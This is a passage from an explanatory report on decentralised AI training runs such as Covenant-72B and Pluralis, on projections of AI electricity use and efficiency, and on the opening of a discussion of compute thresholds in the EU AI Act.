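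Machines can also send only the largest changes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that used a method called SparseLoCo, which divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 biggest changes in each. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, or about 1/146 as many. The machines also took 30 training steps between exchanges, so each uploaded about 1/4,400 as much as in ordinary training.

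Throwing away 98% of the changes would normally damage the model. SparseLoCo limits the damage with error feedback, which keeps what a machine didn't send and adds it to the next round:

sent = Q(Top-k(β × e + Δ))

e_next = β × e + Δ − sent

Here Δ is one machine's change, e is what it has left over from earlier rounds, Top-k selects the biggest entries and Q rounds them to 2 bits. In the Covenant run β was 0.95, so old leftovers faded slowly. If a weight needs a change of 1 unit every round, which is too small to send, the leftover grows from 1 to 1.95, then 2.85, then 3.71, until it ranks among the top 64. The leftover also includes Q's rounding errors.

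Machines can also keep training while their messages travel. By contrast, the machines training INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's 2024 model, paused for seven or eight minutes each time they merged their copies. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version of DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different times, so the machines rarely have to stop. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes a similar method in Psyche, the company's training network, where a machine starts its next step before it has downloaded all the updates from the previous one.

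These methods still have trouble with large numbers of participants. In SparseLoCo, every machine downloads every other machine's update, so traffic grows with each added machine. In *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026), each machine instead selects the weights that changed most and sends them to a few others, chosen afresh every round. The machines' copies of the model are then never quite identical, so they send the new values of those weights rather than the changes, which lets any receiver use them. *SPICE* gave lower loss with less traffic than earlier methods of this kind, but the main test used 32 copies of a model with only 134 million parameters.

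### Splitting the model and the work

Every method so far requires each participant's machine to hold the whole model. Training takes several times as much memory as running a model, because the machine must also store gradients and other values used in training. This excludes almost everyone from training a large model.

The alternative, called pipeline parallelism, is to put different layers on different machines. Each batch of text passes through the machines in order, and the corrections travel back the same way. The machines have to exchange intermediate results constantly, but they spend a smaller share of their time waiting as models grow. Making the layers twice as wide doubles the size of the messages but quadruples the computation. Pluralis has also compressed the messages up to 100-fold, and used this to train a model with 8 billion parameters.

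In a mixture-of-experts model, different machines can hold different experts. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* goes further by giving each block of layers its own training goal, so a worker never needs the other blocks. Its model reached a loss of 1.36 on a small text collection, compared with about 1.32 for a model trained normally. In simulations, results became much worse when fewer than about 60% of the workers' updates arrived in time. These experiments were small, so the 0.04 gap in loss is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

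Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across separate machines, because each can run the model on problems and send back only the text of its attempts. The machines still need fresh copies of the model. A model with 32 billion parameters is 64 GB at 16 bits per parameter, which takes 17 minutes to download at 500 megabits a second. To avoid waiting for each download, the machines use a copy that is a few training steps out of date.

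In 2025, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines over the internet to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model, producing INTELLECT-2. The machines attempting tasks used four times as much compute as those updating the weights, so most of the work could go to scattered hardware. But its successor, INTELLECT-3, was trained in a centralised setting. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes how the company refined another developer's 36-billion-parameter model over the internet, on machines in several data centres. Both projects decentralised the last stage of training but relied on another developer for the first, which usually costs far more.

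Epoch AI estimates that the remedies together could allow a training run of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP on connections similar to INTELLECT-1's, roughly the scale of the leading models of 2023 and 2024. INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP and used only two of the remedies, infrequent exchanges and 8-bit numbers. Moving to 4 bits and sending a quarter of the changes would allow a model eight times larger, which needs 64 times the compute. Overlapping communication with training could allow another fourfold increase in compute. Some of these gains may not combine well, but bandwidth alone no longer rules out large runs.

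### What Covenant-72B achieved

The strongest evidence came in March 2026, when the company Covenant AI released a model with 72 billion parameters, trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Unlike earlier projects, which had approved each participant in advance, the project let anyone join, leave or return during the run. The blockchain network Bittensor paid contributors in its digital currency, TAO.

When anyone can contribute, someone could collect payment for copied or useless updates. To guard against this, Covenant used a scoring system called Gauntlet. A program called the validator measured how much a contributor's update reduced the model's loss on a small sample of text. Each contributor had its own assigned text. If an update helped more on other text, the contributor had probably copied someone else and received a negative score. The validator also kept a running ranking of contributors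 and scaled their updates so that nobody could dominate the average by sending a huge one.

Each round used updates from at most 20 contributors, and from 16.9 on average. About 24 were active at a time, so others could fill in when somebody dropped out. At least 70 took part over the whole run. Contributors trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were busy 94.5% of the time, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1.

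Lidin and colleagues compared the model with two models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and K2 from the open-research project LLM360. They also compared it with two earlier internet-trained models, INTELLECT-1 and Nous Research's Consilience. The compute figures in the table come from the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens), and the scores are percentages.

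| | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B | LLM360 K2 | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 70 billion | 65 billion | 10 billion | 40 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 6.0 × 10^22 | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 32.7 | 24.2 |
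| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 44.8 | 31.1 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 80.9 | 79.6 | 76.0 | 71.8 | 55.8 |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 44.0 | 49.4 | 48.0 | 43.8 | 35.2 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.6 | 82.6 | 82.5 | 77.4 | 76.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 80.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 70.3 | 63.7 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 80.4 | 76.4 | 63.3 | 57.0 |

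Covenant-72B performs about as well as the two centralised models and far better than the earlier internet-trained ones. Consilience did no better on MMLU than random guessing among four answers. Nous Research treated the Consilience run mainly as a feasibility test, and said in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that it would now move "from provability to performance".

The comparison doesn't rule out a loss of quality from training over the internet. Covenant was trained on newer web text than LLaMA-2, and the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment described earlier found that newer text makes training much more efficient. Better text could hide a loss from the compressed updates. To find out, someone would have to train the same large model on the same text in a data centre. Lidin and colleagues mention such a comparison only at small scale.

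The centralised models were also old, as LLaMA-2 came out in 2023 and K2 in 2024. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thinks Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but might seem old-fashioned in 2026. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with projects like Covenant, but the scores support this view. After further training for conversation, Covenant's model solved 26.3% of problems on the MATH test, more than the chat versions of LLaMA-2 (10.7%) and K2 (19.1%). The 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.9%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the distilled model reasons at length before answering and Covenant's doesn't, but users can choose either one.

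Covenant expected each participant to bring at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre chips, so this was not a network of home computers. Renting eight costs about $50 an hour, according to Cruz's *Orion-100B*, which describes a rival project. Covenant's figures for batch size and timing imply a run of about 80 days, so a place for the whole run would have cost nearly $100,000. Seventeen places would have cost about $1.6 million, which is cheap only because the model is small by current standards.

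The connections may have been unusual too. Lidin and colleagues report that the 70-second exchange used links with speeds of up to 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads. But at their compression rate, each update is about 2 GB. At those speeds, uploading one would take more than two minutes, and downloading 19 others would take about ten. The timings would fit much better if the limits were in megabytes, which would make the links eight times as fast. They would then be much faster than most home connections, though still far slower than a data centre's internal network.

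Control was more centralised than participation. The validator chose which updates to use, and everyone exchanged updates through storage run by one company, Cloudflare. Covenant's engineers changed the training schedule twice during the run, once because fewer people than expected had joined and once because progress had slowed.

### What happened after Covenant

On April 9, 2026, a month after the release, Covenant AI left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling a network that was decentralised only in name, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026). Dare said Steeves had cut off payments to Covenant's projects, removed its moderators from community channels and sold tokens to put pressure on the company. Bittensor's token, TAO, fell from $338 to $285 within two hours.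 Steeves denied having the power to suspend payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*.

It's hard to tell from outside who was right, but the dispute showed that a run open to everyone could still depend on a few people who controlled its money and software. It also showed that contributors were exposed to the price of TAO, since they had to pay for chips in ordinary money. According to TAO Daily's *Covenant AI’s TGIF Recap*, Covenant's team had already found that token prices and the cost of B200s left contributors little room to improve their performance.

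Covenant said it would continue elsewhere, but no later model of its own has appeared. The people who took over its part of the network, now called Teutonic, announced that they would train a trillion-parameter model in May 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). There is no public sign that the run took place.

Instead, Teutonic held a contest to improve a much smaller model, as Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes. Anyone could download the current best version, train it further by any method and submit the result. A submission replaced the current version only if it predicted text better by a clear statistical margin. Of the 2,163 submissions judged between June 2 and August 10, 203 succeeded.

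The winning model has 8.6 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as Covenant-72B, yet it averaged 62.3% on 11 tests against Covenant's 57.6%. Nobody has independently reproduced the scores. The developers also haven't said what training text the contestants used or whether it included the test questions, so the winning model's score may be inflated. If the result holds up, it suggests letting many people search for better data and methods can matter more for a small model than combining their chips.

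The contest needs hardly any bandwidth, since contestants only pass on a file of about 17 GB. But they train one after another rather than together, so the model can't be larger than a single contestant can train, which is a severe limit for making a frontier model.

Other projects have tried to use smaller machines. Macrocosmos, the company behind Orion-100B, split a model with 100 billion parameters into 16 stages, each small enough to run on a single A100, an older data-centre chip. Three chips worked on each stage, so the run used 48 chips across five American data centres. Messages between stages were compressed 64-fold, which allowed the run to reach about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. Cruz argues that this opens training to far more people, because one A100 costs about $1.25 an hour.

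A full copy of Orion costs about $20 an hour, compared with $50 for a Covenant participant. But based on the published speeds, Orion's copy does less than half as much computation per hour, so a given amount of training costs about the same with either. Orion's advantage is the low price of joining. Macrocosmos stopped the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. At 9,000 tokens a second, this setup would need almost four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B did.

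Pluralis has gone furthest towards using home computers. It says the 7.5-billion-parameter run it started in September 2025 used more than 1,700 consumer-grade graphics cards. Pluralis describes its newer runs in *What is Agora?*, and the table compares them with Covenant-72B.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
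| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 8 billion | 532 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10^21 |

Of these models, Orion has the most parameters but used only about 1/700 of Covenant's compute. The company 0G describes a test called DiLoCoX that trained an even larger model, with 107 billion parameters, but for only 4,000 steps on a simulated network.

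Pluralis-8B was the largest of the later runs, but a snapshot of its dashboard shows that the company, Pluralis, supplied 92% of the computing power and outside contributors only 8%. The chips ran at 20.5% of their theoretical speed, about half of what a data centre gets with a similar model. So far, the projects that require the least from participants have done the least training, and the largest run needed participants who could afford a small data centre's equipment.

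### Could a network catch up with the frontier?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models. Decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for the frontier. If both trends continue, the gap shrinks by a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 each year:

years to catch up = ln(1,000) ÷ ln(20 ÷ 5) ≈ 5.0

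Epoch AI estimates that decentralised runs would take five and a half years to catch up, which would fit a gap of about 2,000-fold. Either way, they would catch up around 2031. That date depends much more on the growth rate than on the size of the gap.

| Yearly growth of decentralised runs | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap | Years to close a 5,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 5.0 | 6.1 |
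| 10-fold | 10.0 | 12.3 |
| 7-fold | 20.5 | 25.3 |

Decentralised training fell short of the forecast trend in the first year. Covenant-72B was no larger than the runs Epoch AI had already counted, which went up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the known runs since then have been much smaller. If the frontier has grown fivefold, it is now about 5,000 times larger than the largest decentralised run, whereas the trend would have reduced the gap to 250-fold. One year is a short test, since a single big run could change the result. But the 20-fold growth figure comes from a period that began with tiny experiments, and growing 20-fold is much easier when it means renting a few dozen more chips.

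Epoch AI doesn't expect decentralised training to reach the frontier this decade. It uses two older networks to judge how large such training might become. One was Folding@home, whose volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. It peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP a second, about 35 times the speed of Covenant's network, judging by the batch sizes and timings in Covenant's paper. At its peak speed, Folding@home could train a model with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about as much as GPT-4 used.

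Bitcoin suggests a higher upper limit on how much computing a decentralised network could gather. Its miners own equipment worth about $30 billion, enough to build an AI data centre that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Long made a similar comparison in 2024, using electricity. Bitcoin drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, while the chips Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw about 0.24 gigawatts. From this, Long argued that a network that paid its participants might gather more computing power than any company and so train the best models.

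Bitcoin's machines can't train models, so Bitcoin is evidence only of how much money an incentive can attract. It pays miners in a currency that people want to hold whether or not the mining produces anything else. A training network has to pay its contributors with a token or from sales of the model, and if it publishes the weights, anyone can sell access without sharing the income. Folding@home is a better guide to how much computing people will donate, but its volunteers were helping medical research during a pandemic.

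The catch-up calculation requires more growth than even the Bitcoin ceiling allows. If the frontier grows fivefold a year, it becomes about 3,100 times larger in five years, so a network that starts 1,000 times behind has to grow about 3 million-fold to catch up in that time. Epoch AI's ceilings allow the compute of a run to grow only 50- to 5,000-fold. At 20-fold a year, a run would reach those ceilings in one to three years, not the three to six that Epoch AI gives. Better chips would raise the ceilings, but only about fivefold in five years at the 1.4-fold yearly gain per dollar assumed in the $1,000 example.

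Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, a common Nvidia data-centre chip, worldwide at the end of 2025. The largest single site had about 300,000, less than 2% of the total. But if five cloud companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, most of the idle chips are probably theirs too. Everyone else together has perhaps 4.6 million, fifteen times as many as the largest site, and a decentralised network would have to outbid the businesses already renting those chips.

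A decentralised network can be useful without matching the frontier, though. If nobody else published weights, a group with a few million dollars could train a model like Covenant-72B and give it away. The model might be several years behind, but nobody could withdraw it, and it could be unclear who was legally responsible for it. With ten times Covenant's compute, the group would be close to the 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP estimated for Kimi K2.5. The group would also need good data and a lot of reinforcement learning, which connecting more chips doesn't provide.

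### What the largest firms get from the same methods

Google developed DiLoCo and continues to improve it for its own use. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, April 2026) addresses the frequent chip failures that only the biggest developers face. If 1.2 million chips each fail once a year on average, one fails every 26 seconds. In ordinary training all the chips work in step, so one failure can stop the whole run.

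Decoupled DiLoCo divides the chips into groups called learners, which train separately without waiting for each other. A central program collects pieces of the model from whichever learners are ready, waits briefly for slower ones, and counts learners that have processed more text more heavily. If a learner fails, the others keep training, and the failed learner loads the latest weights when it returns.

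In simulations with 1.2 million chips, Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for the best ordinary method, even though that method could also continue with fewer chips after a failure. The same hardware would therefore do about 50% more training. The models' average scores on text were almost the same, at 69.8% and 69.7%, and Decoupled DiLoCo needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Google simulated the failures and tested the method only on models with up to 9 billion parameters, so the benefit to a real frontier run is still uncertain.

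The method also lets a company use spare chips in distant data centres, which can help when local power is limited. In one experiment, the number of learners rose from 4 to 16 whenever extra chips became available. Training finished in 62% of the usual time, compared with 80% for ordinary training given the same extra chips. Older and newer chips could work on the same model without the slower ones holding up the rest.

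An independent network can copy all of this, because Google published it. But Google already owns far more chips, has fast private links between its sites, and doesn't have to pay strangers or check whether they are cheating.

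## Will more efficient AI use less energy?

Training a model at several sites spreads its electricity use over a larger area without reducing the total. Low-energy AI depends instead on improving efficiency. The International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet data centres built for AI used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024.

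Both can be true because the energy spent on running models depends on four things:

total energy = energy per operation × operations per answer × answers per task × number of tasks

Better chips lower the first factor. Better models lower the second, but longer reasoning raises it again. Agents and new users raise the last two. Training adds to the total separately.

### One operation, one answer, one task

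Leading AI chips have done 30% to 40% more operations per unit of energy each year over the past decade, though the gains are slowing. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run on Nvidia servers that draw 10 gigawatts (GW) and have a top speed of 2 × 10^22 FLOP a second. Epoch AI assumes that the servers reach 30% of this speed in practice. That works out at about 0.6 trillion operations per joule, which gives an idea of current efficiency.

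A 500-token answer from a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 7 × 10^13 operations, or 120 joules at that rate. This is 0.03 watt-hours (Wh), enough to run a 10-watt light bulb for 12 seconds. Real services usually need more, because chips that are writing answers spend much of their time waiting for data. The IEA has collected or estimated these figures:

| Use | Origin of the figure | Energy (Wh) |
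|---|---|---|
| Median text prompt to Gemini | Google, 2025 | 0.24 |
| Average ChatGPT query | OpenAI, 2025 | 0.34 |
| Median query to a model with over 200 billion parameters | Microsoft Research estimate | 0.34 |
| Text answer, 70-billion-parameter model | Hugging Face test | 0.05 |
| Text answer, 235-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | Hugging Face test | 0.31 |
| The 70-billion-parameter model with reasoning on | Hugging Face test | 7.6 |
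| Agent task without reasoning | IEA estimate | 1.14 |
| Agent task with reasoning | IEA estimate | 50 |

Google and OpenAI chose what to disclose. Hugging Face tested open models under standard conditions, but its figures cover only the chips' electricity. Even so, all their figures for an ordinary text answer in 2025 are well under 1 Wh. Google also reported that its energy per prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, so today's figure is probably lower.

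Turning on reasoning made the same model use about 150 times as much energy, because it wrote far more text before answering. The IEA intends its agent figures only to show the order of magnitude. They are based on an agent that calls the model four to six times, so an agent that works for hours would use much more.

A small change in what people ask for can therefore cancel a large gain in efficiency. If all requests are for short answers that use 0.05 Wh each, and one in a hundred switches to a reasoning agent that uses 50 Wh, the average energy per request rises elevenfold.

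Energy per completed task also depends on how often the model succeeds. An agent that uses 50 Wh per attempt and succeeds half the time uses an average of 100 Wh per finished job. A larger model that uses 80 Wh per attempt and almost always succeeds would use less energy per finished job.

### The total

Data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. They used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more. The IEA's central projection is 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world demand. In that projection, data centres built for AI more than triple their use to about 465 TWh, accounting for at least two thirds of the growth.

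Ordinary chatbot questions account for very little of the projected growth in energy use. If people asked AI 10 billion questions a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, and each used 1 Wh, a high estimate, the total would be about 3.6 TWh a year. A 1 GW data centre running at full power uses more than twice that. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) concludes that the growth depends on newer uses such as agents.

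Companies don't publish how much of their electricity goes to training, agents, video and other uses. The IEA bases its projections on expected server shipments, so the projections partly reflect what AI companies hope to sell. If agents disappoint, companies could order fewer servers and total electricity use could be lower than projected.

The IEA believes running models already uses more energy than training them, but the largest sites are still growing quickly. It tracked 21 big AI data centres in the United States, each designed for between 600 megawatts and 5 gigawatts (GW). Their combined capacity tripled in 18 months to more than 6 GW. If the compute for the largest training runs keeps growing fivefold a year and chips get 35% more efficient each year, the energy per run will grow about 3.7-fold a year.

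### Where the savings come from

Better chips account for a fairly small part of the tenfold yearly gain. Better algorithms contribute more, and so do several techniques for running trained models.

One is quantization, which lowers the precision of a model's numbers. Researchers at Stanford University and Together AI, a cloud company that hosts open models, measured the energy use of more than 20 models and reported that each step down in precision cut it by a factor of 3 to 3.5 (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025, *Intelligence per Watt*). Rounding errors below 4 bits limit how much further this can go.

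Mixture-of-experts models reduce arithmetic but don't always reduce energy use. The 235-billion-parameter model in the table, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, uses 22 billion parameters per token, so it needs about a third of the arithmetic of the 70-billion-parameter model. Yet it used six times as much energy per answer in the Hugging Face test. It needs more memory, and it may have written longer answers. A busy commercial service would probably benefit more from the design.

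Smaller models save energy more reliably when they are good enough for the job. The IEA observes that companies often use a more capable model than a task requires, because of competition and users' expectations.

Data centres can also waste less electricity on cooling and power distribution. The usual measure is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. The best large sites have a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2, and older ones 1.5 to 1.7. Lowering PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 cuts a site's total electricity use by a quarter, but a company can make that gain only once, mostly when it designs the building.

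### Does efficiency make people use more?

If the energy per answer falls tenfold while the number of answers rises thirtyfold, total energy use triples. For example, a service that gives 1 billion answers a day at 0.3 Wh each uses 300 megawatt-hours a day. At 30 billion answers a day and 0.03 Wh each, it would use 900 megawatt-hours.

This alone doesn't show that efficiency increased the total. Economists use the term "rebound effect" for the extra use that happens because something has become cheaper. If the rebound is large enough to raise total consumption, it becomes the Jevons paradox. To test for it in this example, we need to know how much use would have grown without the gain in efficiency:

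| Growth in use without the gain | Total energy without the gain | Total energy with the gain | Effect of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2 times the original | 3 times | Raises energy use by 50% |
| 3-fold | 3 times | 3 times | None |
| 10-fold | 10 times | 3 times | Cuts energy use by 70% |
| 30-fold | 30 times | 3 times | Cuts energy use by 90% |

Only the first row is an example of the Jevons paradox, although total use triples in all four.

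The IEA mentions the paradox as one reason AI's electricity use is rising, but its data don't distinguish between these cases. If the energy per task really fell tenfold in 2025, a 50% rise in electricity use would power about 15 times as much work of the same kind. Major providers reported that their active users had only tripled in the past year, so much of the growth must have come from heavier use per person, from training or from agents running unattended. Some of it happened because AI became cheaper, and some because the models became able to do things people wanted.

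Price changes for an unchanged model would give better evidence. DeepSeek's price rise in August 2026 is a possible test. Researchers could compare use of its models before and after the rise, including on other companies' servers, with use of similar models whose prices stayed the same. They would also have to count customers who switched to another model as still using AI. If a threefold rise in price cut total use by more than two thirds, demand would be price-sensitive enough for the paradox to occur.

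The size of the rebound probably depends on the kind of efficiency. An AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt to build, according to the IEA. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, supplying that kilowatt for five years costs about $3,500, less than a tenth of the construction cost. Better cooling therefore barely changes the price of an answer and shouldn't attract many new users. An algorithm that halves the number of chips needed lowers the price much more.

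But companies that are short of power can use up either kind of saving. A site with a 1,000 MW grid connection can run 625 MW of computers at a PUE of 1.6, or 833 MW at a PUE of 1.2. If the owner adds the extra computers, the site does a third more work and uses as much electricity as before.

The IEA also has a high-efficiency scenario, in which companies choose smaller models and move more work onto local devices. The IEA assumes that demand for AI grows as it does in the central projection, so the scenario leaves out any rebound. The IEA now expects this scenario to diverge from the central one later than it expected in 2025, because investment has been strong and AI agents have become popular.

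### Would running AI locally save energy?

Shrinking a model saves energy wherever it runs, but moving a model from a busy data centre to a laptop without shrinking it usually wastes energy. Luccioni combines the two changes in arguing that distillation and quantization, which shrink models, save energy by letting them run on a laptop or phone.

The main reason is batching: a data centre processes many users' requests together, so they share the energy cost of each reading of the weights. Roughly:

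energy per token = R ÷ B + U

When a chip processes a batch of users together, they share the energy used to read the model's weights, but the chip still has to do some work separately for each user. A laptop running a 17.5-gigabyte model for one person reads the whole model for every token, while a data centre serving 64 people at once with the same model reads about 0.27 gigabytes per token.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that a data-centre chip got 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per joule with a batch of 64 as with single queries. The gain is less than 64-fold because of U, which in this formula would be about 4% to 8% of R. Even without batching, Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip got 1.6 to 2.3 times as much accuracy per joule as Apple's M4 Max, a chip for high-end personal computers, when running the same models. If the two advantages multiply, a busy data centre is roughly 20 to 45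 times as efficient as an M4 Max running single queries.

These measurements leave out cooling, which a laptop hardly needs. But even in an older data centre, cooling and other overheads add only 50% to 70% to the energy used, far too little to close the gap. Having few users matters more, because a server that a company buys for its own office and leaves idle most of the day loses most of the benefit of batching and still uses power while idle.

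The study is named after its main measure, accuracy divided by power. This improved 5.3-fold for local models between 2023 and 2025, with better models contributing 3.1-fold and better chips 1.7-fold. But power is the rate at which a device uses energy, so a device that draws less power can still use more energy if it runs for longer. A laptop that draws 40 watts for a minute uses 2,400 joules, while a server chip that draws 700 watts for two seconds uses 1,400. Accuracy per joule is the better guide to an electricity bill, and it improved 18-fold. Some of that gain reflects a weak starting point, since the 2023 result came from a graphics card Nvidia was already selling in 2019.

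The same study provides stronger evidence for local models when it compares them with much larger ones. Saad-Falcon and colleagues collected about a million single questions from real chats and reasoning tests. The best local model answered 71.3% of them successfully, and at least one of more than 20 local models succeeded on 88.7%. For chats, success meant that an AI judge rated the answer at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B. Reaching 88.7% also requires choosing the right model for each question, which the researchers could do only with hindsight.

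They then simulated a day with 80.2 million queries. Sending easy queries to small models on M4 Max computers and the rest to Qwen3-235B in a data centre saved 80.4% of the energy if the system always chose the right model. The saving fell to 64.3% if it chose correctly 80% of the time, and to 48.4% if it did so 60% of the time. The data centre handled queries in batches of 16, so the comparison didn't understate its efficiency by making it process them one at a time.

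Still, the savings look too large. The perfect system moved 80.7% of queries to local machines and saved 80.4% of the energy. If all queries needed about the same energy and computation in the data centre, the local machines used less than a hundredth as much energy per query but, based on the reported savings in computation, did about a twenty-fourth as much computation. Both figures can be right only if the M4 Max uses far less energy per operation than a data-centre chip, which contradicts the paper's other measurements. It is safer to treat 80% as an upper limit.

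Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the savings mainly to the smaller models rather than the local hardware. A company could get those savings by running the same small models in its data centre, and could save more energy by batching the queries. Running small models in a few busy data centres may therefore use the least energy, and would keep AI centralised.

Moving AI onto devices can also hide energy use, because data-centre statistics don't include the electricity used by phones, cars or robots. The IEA warns that large numbers of such devices could use a lot in total even if each is efficient. A fall in data-centre energy use would be good evidence of an overall saving only if someone also measured the energy used by devices.

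### Could new hardware change this?

Some specialised chips already save energy in measured tests. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that SambaNova's data-centre chip, the SN40L, got 6.5 to 7.4 times as much accuracy per joule as the M4 Max. This is about three to four times the B200's result. But the test used single queries, and the B200's disadvantage might shrink in a busy service, where batching already saves much of the energy spent on reading weights.

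Other designs are meant to reduce the energy needed to move data. Manufacturers can stack memory directly on top of processors to shorten the distance data travels, though the stack is harder to cool and to make. They can also replace electrical connections with optical ones. Optical links are entering production for switches between racks of servers. The IEA expects optical links between individual chips from around 2027 or 2028, but considers the effect on whole data centres uncertain.

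Brain-inspired, or neuromorphic, chips keep memory and processing close together, and many of them compute only when a signal arrives. In principle this would help a personal device most, because it can't spread the energy used to read a model's weights across many users. But efficiency on a small task is weak evidence that a chip would run a large language model efficiently. Frontier AI companies still depend on conventional digital chips. A neuromorphic system would be a serious alternative if it ran a current model at the same quality and speed but used less energy per completed task, including the energy used by the rest of the machine.

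Large companies could also buy any such chip. It would favour decentralisation only if it helped a single user much more than it helped a data centre serving thousands.

### When there isn't enough electricity

Power supply may limit AI's energy use sooner than efficiency does. In many places, new data centres wait five to ten years for a grid connection, and gas turbines take about five years to arrive. In Texas, large users, mostly data centres, had asked for more than 230 GW of connections by January 2026, although the state's highest demand ever was 85 GW. In the UK, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Many of these projects will never be built, since developers often apply for more power than they use.

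In November 2026, the IEA's yearly *World Energy Outlook* warned that data-centre investment was pushing grids close to their limits, as 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026) reports. Because of these limits, the IEA has kept its projection for 2030 close to last year's even though investment has soared. It thinks demand after 2030 could exceed its central projection as factories and grids catch up.

Local opposition, driven by worries about electricity prices and the environment, also slows construction. It blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. Companies can build elsewhere, so a blocked project doesn't necessarily reduce total construction.

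Some developers plan to generate their own power from gas. The IEA estimates that to make this reliable, they have to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs. It could be cheaper to use the grid and cut back when demand from everyone else is highest. Epoch AI cites research suggesting that the US grid could support 76 GW of new data centres if they did this for about 22 hours a year.

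A developer can also split a training run between sites that each have some spare power. Epoch AI's 10 GW example uses 23 sites near existing gas plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. About 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre connect them in a ring.

The run trains a model with 72 trillion parameters. The sites use data parallelism and combine their gradients about every five seconds. At 16 bits per parameter, over links that carry 6 × 10^15 bits a second, sending the data takes:

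(72 × 10^12) × 16 ÷ (6 × 10^15) ≈ 0.19 seconds

The signals take about another 0.02 seconds to travel, for a total of about 0.22 seconds. Even if the chips were idle during that time, a 100-day run would take less than five extra days. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Ordinary internet connections couldn't do this, so the example is of little use to independent groups training over the internet.

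Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large single sites, which are simpler to run, and to split a training run only when they can't get enough power in one place. The IEA's data fit this. Of the 21 large American sites it tracked, 19 are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people, and new data centres around the world are still clustering.

Splitting the run would make it easier to power but wouldn't reduce its energy use. At 10 GW for 100 days, it would use 24 TWh, about 5% of what all the world's data centres used in 2025. It would use slightly more if the chips had to wait for the network.

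## What do today's compute thresholds assume about AI's future?

Legislators have had to write rules for advanced AI without knowing how widely it will spread. Many chose a compute threshold. A developer estimates how many operations it used to train a model and takes on extra duties if the total exceeds the threshold. The main thresholds are 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). They work well only if some assumptions about how companies build AI stay true, and some laws depend on these assumptions much more than others.

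### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and offers it in the EU under their own name, whether for money or free. The Act defines such a model as one that shows "significant generality" and can do many different tasks competently, with no numerical threshold.

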